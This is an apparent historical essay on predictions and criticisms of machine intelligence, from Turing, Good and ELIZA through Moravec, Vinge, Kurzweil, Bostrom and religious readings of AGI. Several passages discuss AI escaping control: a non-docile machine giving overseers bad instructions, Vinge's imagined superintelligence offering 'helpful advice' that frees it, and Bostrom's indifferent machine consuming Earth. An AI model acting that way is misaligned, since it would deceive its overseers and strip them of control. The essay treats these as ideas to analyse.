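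The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised a more substantial objection in 1949, when he said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody can be sure that any other person thinks either, and that people get by with "the polite convention that everyone thinks". His answer works against critics who set a stricter test for machines than for other people, unless the stricter test is justified, and it may be. Other people have bodies and brains like our own, so it is reasonable to suppose that they have similar experiences. We don't have that reason to suppose the same of a digital computer. Tim Maudlin's recent objection to the *Nature* comment on AGI rests on the same point.

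### Good's last invention

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* contains the argument behind most later discussion of superintelligence. It has five steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
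2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often drop this condition, as the quotation site organism.earth does. The condition is also strange, because people would depend on the machine for instructions on controlling it, and a machine that was not docile could give them bad instructions.

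Good's ultraintelligent machine would be the greatest tool ever built because it could outthink everyone, but for the same reason people would no longer be the best thinkers. Even if the machine were obedient and left people in charge, they would be far behind it intellectually. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world and valued the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". It might let humanity survive indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant. He nevertheless opened the article by saying that human survival depended on building it soon. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected the word should be "extinction" instead of "survival".

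Critics who thought machines could never match people rejected Good's starting point. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden raised a more practical objection. He said on television in 1962 that nobody would bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a poor bargain, but replied that it could be made ultraintelligent for perhaps double the cost, though he gave no evidence for that figure.

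The step from better designers to an explosion is also open to dispute, though Good called it unquestionable. If every generation of machines designs a successor 10% better than itself, ability grows without limit. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the first gain is 10% of the original level, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever without ever getting more than 20% better than the first. Speed matters too, since even a brilliant design may have to wait for slow experiments and factories. According to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, how fast intelligence grows when it is reinvested in improving itself is an open problem. METR's estimate of faster progress inside Anthropic is evidence that the feedback Good described exists, but it doesn't show how far that feedback will go.

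### The dated forecasts

Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and other researchers made similarly bold predictions. In 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems from a standard logic textbook. The next year Simon gave a talk, written with Newell, in which he announced that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also said that people would have to consider their role in a world where machines surpassed them in intellectual power and speed, but that the same research would help them understand their own minds more deeply.

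| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator will be right no more than 70% of the time | About 2000 | A language model did it in a 2025 study |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will prove an important new theorem | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996 |
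| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Nobody had built one by 2000 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Nowhere near true in 1985 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: people will substantially solve the problem of creating AI | Within a generation | Not solved by the 1990s |

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years and would reach genius level a few months later. The forecast became notorious, but Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

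The forecasters had seen programs solve small, tidy problems and assumed that the same methods, scaled up, would solve large, untidy ones. In many cases, the number of possibilities to search grew much faster than computing power. Turing expected that a computer able to win his imitation game would have storage for about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Ordinary home computers had more than that by 2000, but researchers still lacked a way to use it to win the game. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's 2025 study, participants chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. When the machine was GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular kind of person, participants took it for the human 73% of the time.

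These records are a good reason to distrust the founders' predicted dates. They are a weaker reason to doubt that the machines were possible, since the predicted chess champion and theorem did arrive, about 30 years late. Anyone who concluded in 1975 that a computer would never beat the world champion was more wrong than Simon.

### What computers couldn't do

Turing had expected people to say, "You will never be able to make one to do X." His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humor, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He said people usually gave no argument for these claims. They had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each good for one narrow purpose, and assumed that machines had to be like that.

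Mortimer Taube and Hubert Dreyfus did give arguments. Taube, an American librarian and information scientist, argued in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961) that computers handle only formal symbols, that ordinary language doesn't reduce to formal rules, and that machine translation in the strict sense was therefore impossible. The evidence seemed to favor him at first. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. Today people use machine translation routinely. Taube could reply that the machine still doesn't know what the words mean, but that is a different claim, and much harder to test.

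Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT, compared AI to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Early programs searched through possibilities according to explicit rules, and he argued that people don't think that way. A strong chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, and a listener picks the right meaning of an ambiguous word without going through the others. To give a computer this ability, programmers would have to write down everything people know about ordinary life. They would also need rules for when each fact is relevant, and then more rules for applying those rules, with no obvious end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing, which computers lack, make some things in any situation already matter to them.

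AI researchers were delighted when Dreyfus, who had mocked chess programs for playing badly, lost to MIT's Mac Hack in 1967. He replied that he had only reported how badly the existing programs played. The loss did little to weaken his main argument, because Mac Hack won by searching through moves.

Since then computers have learned to recognize faces, cope with ambiguous sentences and pick out what is relevant in a long conversation, all of which Dreyfus thought beyond rule-following programs. The systems that do these things are neural networks that learned from enormous numbers of examples instead of following rules people wrote, so Dreyfus was right that the methods of the 1960s would fail. His larger claim, that general intelligence needs a body and human needs, has held up much less well. In the introduction to a 1992 edition of his book, he doubted that a neural network would generalize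 as people do unless it shared a great deal of their makeup. Large language models share very little of it, and some serious researchers now call them generally intelligent. Whether anything matters to such a system is still an open question, but these systems seem able to solve doctoral-level problems either way.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had left Nazi Germany as a boy, built a program that seemed to understand people and then spent much of his life warning about it. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the program, which holds a typed conversation by following a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly turns patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies,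 "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking.

ELIZA scans the typed sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates that split a sentence into parts and recipes that build a reply from the parts. One template matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The recipe inserts the third part into a fixed phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program needs no information about what "hate" means, so a nonsense word would work just as well.

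Keywords also have ranks. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so the program replies, "Who in particular are you thinking of?" The question sounds perceptive, but it comes from Weizenbaum's own observation that people who say "everybody" usually mean somebody in particular. When the program finds no keyword, it falls back on remarks such as "Please go on", or returns to something the user said earlier about "my" mother or "my" boyfriend. It uses every available reply before repeating one.

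Weizenbaum reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he told the story that made the program famous. His secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it and, after typing a few sentences, asked him to leave the room. At Stanford, the visiting Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov tried a similar program, also called Doctor, by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby. McCorduck (2020) recounts in *The Promise of the Doctor Program* that Yershov typed that he was tired of being away from home. The computer printed "Tell me about your family", and he confided his worries about his wife and children while other people watched.

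Colby wanted to use such programs to treat patients. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) proposed a system that could handle "several hundred patients an hour", as quoted by EMHIC Global, a digital mental health network. According to lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, Weizenbaum was also shocked that other people decided ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

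By 1976 Weizenbaum was writing that very short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation*). His evidence is thin. The secretary knew what she was using, and she may have wanted her employer out of the room for the same reason she wouldn't write her diary in front of him. In the 1967 paper, he also says he told first-time users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist. At that time he took the secretary's request as a sign that the program worked well. The stories do show how readily people confide in something that appears to listen, even when they know it doesn't. When Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their 2025 study, people mistook it for the human 23% of the time.

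### Weizenbaum's refusal

Weizenbaum (1976), in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, distinguished deciding, a calculation that a computer can in principle do, from choosing, which takes judgment. He regarded the capacity to choose as what makes people human. He wanted to keep computers away from tasks such as legal judgments, psychotherapy and planning battles.

John McCarthy, who had given AI its name and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, took Weizenbaum's book to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied saying this and quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might reach. He claimed that a computer learns about the world differently from someone who grows up human, so its intelligence will always be alien in some human affairs. This departs from his 1967 paper, where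 he had said that no person fully understands another either, and that a machine was in no worse a position than he was, as a man, to understand "female jealousy".

A sufficiently good machine might refute that argument. Language models have learned a surprising amount about human affairs from what people have written, without growing up at all. But Weizenbaum also had an argument that doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. He feared that patients of a computer therapist would come to see themselves as objects, and that this "image of what it means to be human" would be too damaging to human culture. He compared them to surgeons who spend years treating patients as things to cut and sew and end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. McCarthy saw no objection if the machine cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" some mental disorders too.

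Colby answered that patients in state hospitals might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky, and that a machine was better than nothing. This is a powerful reply, because the shortage of therapists was plain to see, while Weizenbaum was predicting a harm that nobody had observed, unlike the effects of lobotomy, which doctors could see in their patients. Weizenbaum's argument works better for acts that matter because a person performs them, such as an apology or perhaps a judge's sentence. Therapy is harder to classify, because a patient who wants to sleep again may not care who or what helps, but a patient who wants somebody to listen does not get that from a program.

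Weizenbaum also warned that societies build computers into their institutions until they can no longer remove them. Replying to Carr (2008) in *Eliza's World*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly replaced "computer" with "printing" in this passage and found that it read just as well. He concluded that a technology isn't worrying just because it is pervasive and irreversible. He is right, but this doesn't answer Weizenbaum's case against computer therapists and judges, because nobody proposed using printing presses in those roles.

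Several scientists who reviewed the book had mixed feelings. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg called the book a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" in *Weizenbaum book* (1976), a review he sent to McCarthy. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought even readers who already understood computers could use the book's challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

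### The moving criterion

The writer Pamela McCorduck interviewed the founders of AI for her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979). She noticed that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking.'" Packt's *Always one step ahead* quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler making the same point: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." It gives the example of A* search, a method of finding the shortest route that counted as AI in the 1960s and is now a routine algorithm.

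Turing and Weizenbaum had each noticed part of this earlier. Turing found that explaining how a machine might do something people called impossible made little impression on them, because they thought any mechanical method "really rather base". Weizenbaum opened his ELIZA paper with the observation that a program loses its magic once somebody explains it. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reclassify ELIZA in this way, and they would have been right to do so.

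The moving criterion is hard to treat as a defense of human pride, because a machine's success sometimes does show that the task needed less than people thought. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, American Heritage recalls, most people concluded that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations. Good had said as much in 1965, when he wrote that much of the imagination in chess is routine to a master. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* extends the point to every computer, arguing that computers' feats are evidence of human progress in giving instructions, not of thinking in the machine. The critics were not alone in choosing chess as the test. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue did not do that, since it examined about 200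 million positions a second and could only play chess.

A test can be a good measure of intelligence in people but a bad one in machines. Kasparov could not examine 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did, so he had to play well by some other means, and those means may deserve the admiration. It is therefore consistent to dismiss Deep Blue and still admire Kasparov, though some people argue otherwise.

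Still, this defense weakens as machines become more general. Critics can easily say that chess or translation takes less intelligence than people supposed, but they will find it harder to say so about everything a single system can do, particularly if it also writes programs and proves theorems. They can protect themselves from the charge of moving the criterion by saying in advance what would change their minds. ARC Prize's staff declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI because their games are more predictable than the real world. Whether that is a good reason will depend on what they say about the next test.

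McCorduck was not neutral about AI. She was a close friend of the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and later wrote a book with him, in which they complained that most intellectuals "live in a dream world" about computers. The New York Review of Books pointed out that Feigenbaum had helped to found two companies that sold AI software. But McCorduck openly acknowledged that whether smart computers really think depends on how thinking is defined. Her answer was no for anyone who insists that thinking happens only inside a human skull, and yes for anyone who counts making difficult judgments and acting on them as thinking.

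### Children at the beach

The sociologist and psychologist Sherry Turkle was more interested in what people think about when they use computers than in whether computers think. For *The Second Self* (1984), she spent six years interviewing more than 400 people, about half of them children, and watching them in schools, homes, computer clubs and laboratories at MIT. She called the computer an "evocative object", meaning one that gets people to reflect on themselves.

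In one of Sherry Turkle's best-known scenes, children on a beach play with Merlin, an electronic toy that plays tic-tac-toe. Robert, aged seven, tries a winning trick he has seen a friend use, but the game ends in a draw, so he accuses Merlin of cheating and throws it into the sand. Another boy tells him that Merlin doesn't know if it cheats and isn't alive. A third agrees that it doesn't know, but thinks it is smart enough to make the right noises. Jenny, who is six, objects that Merlin can't have cheated, then, because "knowing is part of cheating". The children's argument about the game had become one about whether an act like cheating requires a mind.

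The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had found that children decide whether something is alive by how it moves, and that older children count only things that move by themselves. The children Turkle studied couldn't judge computers that way, since computers hardly move. They argued instead about psychological questions, such as whether the machine knew things, had feelings or meant to do what it did. Older children were willing to grant computers intelligence and said that people were special because they have emotions. Turkle noticed that this reversed an old tradition in which people compared themselves with animals and saw reason as what set them apart.

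Many of the programmers she met, by contrast, described their own minds in the language of their work and talked about debugging their habits or running several processes at once. Some MIT students had taken up Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of many simple agents, none of them intelligent, and concluded that there was no "I" in charge. Freud had offered people a similarly humiliating idea, but these students often found it exciting. Some of them had evidently come to see themselves as machines, as Weizenbaum had feared people would, but this did not obviously make them miserable.

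Turkle chose many of her subjects because they were deeply involved with computers, and many lived around Boston, so her interviews can't show how common these reactions were. They also don't show that the children were defending themselves against anything. A child who says that people are different because they have feelings may just be explaining how people differ from computers, and she would give a different answer if asked how people differ from cats.

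## The singularity, the coining of AGI and the comparison with religion, 1983 to 2014

Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but he had no method for working out the date. Later writers estimated how much computing a brain does, then used the rate at which computers were getting cheaper to calculate when a machine would match it. They also wrote a great deal about what would happen to people after that.

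### Moravec's surgeon

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain in *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers had already written programs that do roughly the same job. The retina sends about ten results a second down each of a million nerve fibers, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each result. The retina therefore does the work of a billion instructions a second, about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise between the two and got 10 trillion instructions a second for a human brain.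 Computing had become a thousand times cheaper every twenty years since the start of the century, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030.

The compromise hardly matters. At Moravec's rate, computers become ten times as powerful in under seven years, so using 1,000 or 100,000 instead would have moved the dates by less than seven years. It matters far more whether a computer as fast as a brain will soon be as intelligent as one. Moravec expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robotics. He thought engineers would add abilities a few at a time, much as evolution had in animals, but language models were developed without most of that sequence.

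In *Mind Children*, Moravec foresaw a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He didn't mind this, since he regarded the machines as humanity's children, but he didn't want to miss the fun. He thought a very long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

His solution was an operation in which the patient lies awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimeters of the brain and writes a program that behaves in the same way. The patient can press a button to let the program take over from that tissue, and release it to switch back, until satisfied that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the tissue and repeats the process one layer deeper. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a "shiny new body".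 Because the procedure is gradual, there is no moment at which the patient obviously dies. A skeptic can reply that the program would report feeling no difference whether or not the patient was still there.

Moravec did not expect these patients to remain themselves for long. They could run a thousand times faster, copy themselves and merge their memories with other people's. Eventually, he wrote, they would mostly remember things that had happened to somebody else. People could keep up with the machines only by giving up much of what made them individuals. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, Leithauser remarked that Moravec was asking readers to redraw the tree of life so that its main division fell between organic and inorganic life. Butler had proposed much the same thing, partly as a joke, in 1863.

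### Vinge's dates

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the name "singularity" for the creation of minds greater than human ones. In a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, he compared this coming change to the center of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of history approaching an "essential singularity", but he seems to have meant technical progress in general.

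In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterward. AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Like Moravec, whom he cited, he based his prediction mainly on the trend in hardware.

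Vinge explained the speed of the change by comparing it with evolution. Natural selection tests an invention by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can ask "what if?" in their heads, which solves many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a mind that asked such questions much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. Such a mind might come from a computer program, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

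Good had hoped that a superintelligent machine would be docile. Vinge replied that it would no more be a human "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also set them free. Vinge argued that building in strict rules wouldn't work either, because they would make the machine less capable than a competitor's unrestricted one. He also thought governments couldn't stop the race, since each would fear that another would get there first.

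Vinge considered human extinction possible, but even the best outcome troubled him. A mind that lived forever without growing would come to resemble a tape loop, and one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with its original self. Superhuman minds might also copy and merge parts of themselves, as Moravec's patients did. Vinge therefore considered humanity's loss of "center stage" a smaller problem than the damage to "our most deeply held notions of being". Copernicus and Darwin had, by Freud's account, lowered humanity's rank, but neither had questioned whether a person is one continuing self.

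He also described what people would see if he was wrong. The brain might be far more powerful than most researchers thought, and hardware improvements would then level off in the early 2000s without any machine ever becoming conscious.

### Kurzweil's law

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) built a general theory around these trends and called it the law of accelerating returns. In a Q&A about the book, he compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can predict very reliably how the whole gas behaves. Similarly, he said, nobody can tell which project will succeed, but information technology as a whole doubles in power about every year.

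Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain would take 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. At the rate of growth he projected, the higher figure would delay the match by only ten years. Supercomputers already ran at 100 trillion calculations a second, ten times what Moravec had thought necessary, but they did not think like people, and Kurzweil acknowledged that the argument was now about software. He proposed to solve the software problem by studying the brain. He thought that scientists would have effective models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s, that machines would reach human intelligence by the end of that decade, and that the singularity would come in 2045.

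The 2045 date is less exact than it sounds. Kurzweil calculated that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* explains that he rejected the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. If he had considered a factor of a million profound enough, his growth rate would have given 2035.

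Kurzweil predicted that people would keep up with machines by merging with them. Robots the size of blood cells would keep people healthy and link their brains to computers, and by the 2030s most of their thinking would be nonbiological. In his "human body version 2.0", nanobots could deliver nutrients straight to the blood, so people could eat purely for pleasure. He took the dangers seriously, especially engineered viruses, but he thought that giving up the technology would only drive it underground.

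Nobody had a working model of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has held up much better, since some researchers believe that general intelligence has already arrived. But AI systems gained their abilities mainly by learning from examples, not through models of the brain as he had expected.

### A new name for an old goal

Kurzweil contrasted "strong AI", meaning AI at the human level, with "narrow AI", which matches or beats people at specific tasks such as reading electrocardiograms. By 2005 narrow AI was widespread, so researchers who wanted to build a whole mind needed a more specific name for their work than "AI". "Strong AI" was awkward because the philosopher John Searle had used it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind.

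In 1997, Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a paper on the military dangers of nanotechnology. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the term. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book of essays on thinking machines, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the same phrase. The book came out in 2007, and annual AGI conferences began the next year.

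The new name stressed breadth. Goertzel and Legg wanted a machine that, unlike Deep Blue, could move between tasks as people do. They could try to build one without first settling whether it would be conscious. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, called AGI a "less ambiguous" term than AI for a machine with human-level abilities. The term was less ambiguous, although people now disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies as AGI.

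### Bostrom's gorillas

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom mostly avoided the word "singularity" because he thought it had picked up almost millenarian associations, like those of movements awaiting a coming paradise. He reported polls in which the typical researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050, rather than predicting a year himself.

Bostrom compared humans with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do, because people are more intelligent. If machines became more intelligent than people, human survival would depend on the machines in the same way. The machines wouldn't need to hate anyone, just as people who clear a forest need not hate the gorillas living in it. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture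 about prime numbers, turns the Earth into computing hardware to help with the calculation. (Mathematicians did get a proof with AI in November 2026 and the Earth survived, but Bostrom had a far more powerful machine in mind.)

One objection to the gorilla comparison is that humans will design the machines and can try to choose their goals, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Bostrom agreed that this is a real advantage, and much of the book is about how hard it would be to use. Vinge had concluded that controlling a superhuman machine was hopeless, but Bostrom treated control as an unsolved research problem that academics could work on and donors could fund.

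Both groups responded to the book. Oxford University Press published it, and prominent moral philosophers such as Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and gave $10 million for AI safety research the following January. In 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

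### The pattern of apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks Moravec and Kurzweil were retelling an old religious story. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified the main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation. Believers feel alienated in a corrupt world, long for God to replace it with a heavenly one, and expect purified bodies so they can live there. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, added a sharp division between mind and body, which reappears in AI literature as a division between software and hardware.

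The idea of a corrupt world is the least convincing of the parallels with religion. Moravec complained that too much of what a mind has learned dies with its body, and he described an "uneasy truce" between the two, but he was criticizing a design and blamed nobody for it. Apocalyptic writers blamed sin and wicked rulers, and thought things would get worse until God stepped in. Kurzweil, by contrast, believed that progress had been speeding up for as long as there had been life.

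Kurzweil places the coming break in 2045, when he expects progress to become too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. In his account, though, nothing from outside history causes the break, and his curve of progress is as smooth in 2045 as in any other year. Vinge is closer to the religious pattern, since he expected all the old rules to fail "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

Geraci's example of the purified realm is the universe "waking up" in Kurzweil's book. Moravec ends his article by imagining a civilization that spreads outward from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind", possibly until the whole universe thinks. It also takes in what dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid have learned. However, no one is judged before entering, and there is no final rest because the civilization never stops improving itself.

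The religious and technological visions are most alike in promising new bodies. Paul tells the Corinthians that the dead will rise with bodies that cannot decay, and Moravec and Kurzweil both offer bodies that people can repair or replace indefinitely. But unlike Paul's believers, who are still themselves when they rise, the people in Moravec's account gradually merge into one another.

So Geraci is right about much of the plot, but Moravec's and Kurzweil's futures lack Revelation's moral. Revelation promises persecuted believers that God will punish their oppressors and reward them for staying faithful. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's futures, people get new bodies, but not as a reward for faith or goodness.

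Geraci also believes that the resemblance comes from borrowing. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an excerpt from a later book, he traces the salvation that technology promises back to Christian theology. Kurzweil knew about religion from growing up in a Unitarian church whose pupils studied each faith for six months, and he called one part of his book "The Singularity as Transcendence". But he also recalls the Tom Swift Jr. adventure books, in which a young inventor saves the day with a clever idea, and their influence on his forecasts is easier to see than Revelation's. People who don't want to die may also imagine better bodies without drawing on Paul. Syed Mustafa Ali has criticized Geraci's account for leaving out the history of race and colonialism, a criticism that Geraci and Robinson called powerful.

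### What the resemblance can show

Moravec's forecast could be true even if he had copied it from Revelation, because an idea's source doesn't determine whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had a beginning, and some scientists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers detected the faint radiation that a hot beginning would have left behind. Lemaître's religion had no bearing on whether they should look for it. A forecaster's hope of salvation, like the wishes Turing suspected in his critics, matters mainly when he asks to be trusted without giving reasons.

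*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) makes a related distinction between serious hypotheses about superintelligence and "pulp" ones from Hollywood. *The Terminator* has a malevolent machine that hunts people, but most essays on the subject explicitly reject that scenario and describe the danger as a machine that is indifferent to people. Showing that the film is absurd, or that it resembles a tale of demons, therefore does not address Bostrom's argument about gorillas.

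The religious comparison is more useful for explaining how people talk and behave. It helps explain the tone, since Vinge imagined the singularity looming "vaster and vaster" over human affairs and ended his paper with a remark of Freeman Dyson's about God. It also helps explain the community, whose believers called themselves Singularitarians and had an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. And it may explain some of the certainty. Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, a strong claim about an event he considered impossible to see beyond. But he also listed signs that would prove him wrong, which prophets rarely do.

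Geraci's reading has become popular again as AI has improved. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds in today's technology industry the old promise that technology will fix a broken world and an imperfect body. Grba (2026), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, lists religiosity among the sources of speculation about AI, alongside science fiction and "intellectual charlatanism". Connell Vaughan uses the word "GPTheology" for the habit of treating chatbots as semi-divine oracles. This sort of religion differs from Kurzweil's because people can already ask the oracle questions. National Catholic Reporter's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* finds such language increasingly common in the industry.

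The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, takes the comparison furthest. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world, and Lindsay finds one in beliefs about AGI, in which the faithful upload their minds and everyone else suffers the robot apocalypse. Some of the people he discusses use Christian terms themselves. The investor Peter Thiel has warned that fears about AI and the climate could lead to a global tyranny, which he calls the antichrist, and has suggested Eliezer Yudkowsky as a candidate. Yudkowsky's own prediction includes no paradise for believers, since he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if people build it under anything like present conditions.

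Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. By AGI he means a single system that exceeds people in all cognitive areas, which is closer to superintelligence, so Astra doesn't refute him. He bases his estimate on the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn", much as Dreyfus had argued that nothing matters to a machine. The religious comparison doesn't support the estimate. Lindsay also accuses writers on AGI of contradicting themselves because they expect it to bring both order and chaos. That is a contradiction only if they expect both in the same place at the same time, and many of them are describing alternative outcomes.

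### Do forecasters expect to be saved?

One version of the religious reading can be tested. If forecasters are hoping that a machine will save them from death, they should expect the machine to arrive shortly before they would otherwise die. Kevin Kelly named this idea the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, partly after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes. She had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds, and found that each predictor would turn 70 around the predicted date. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly heard the story from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

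Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on human-level AI, using a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when somebody gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could also estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's estimated death. About 17% would have done so if the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after death.

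A later check by AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, supports the same conclusion. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, old forecasters would predict a much shorter wait than young ones. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions. It found almost no relationship between age and the predicted wait (a correlation of -0.017).

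This is good evidence that fear of death doesn't determine the dates people give for human-level AI. As AI Impacts points out, it is weaker evidence about the dates they give for uploading or the singularity, because those might save someone's life. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, clearly hopes to live to 2045, when he will be 97. He co-wrote a book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for an old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. About a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead, far enough off that the forecaster's career would be nearly over before the forecast could be proved wrong. They also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala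 had apparently misread a column about how each person had reached the prediction, so that Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

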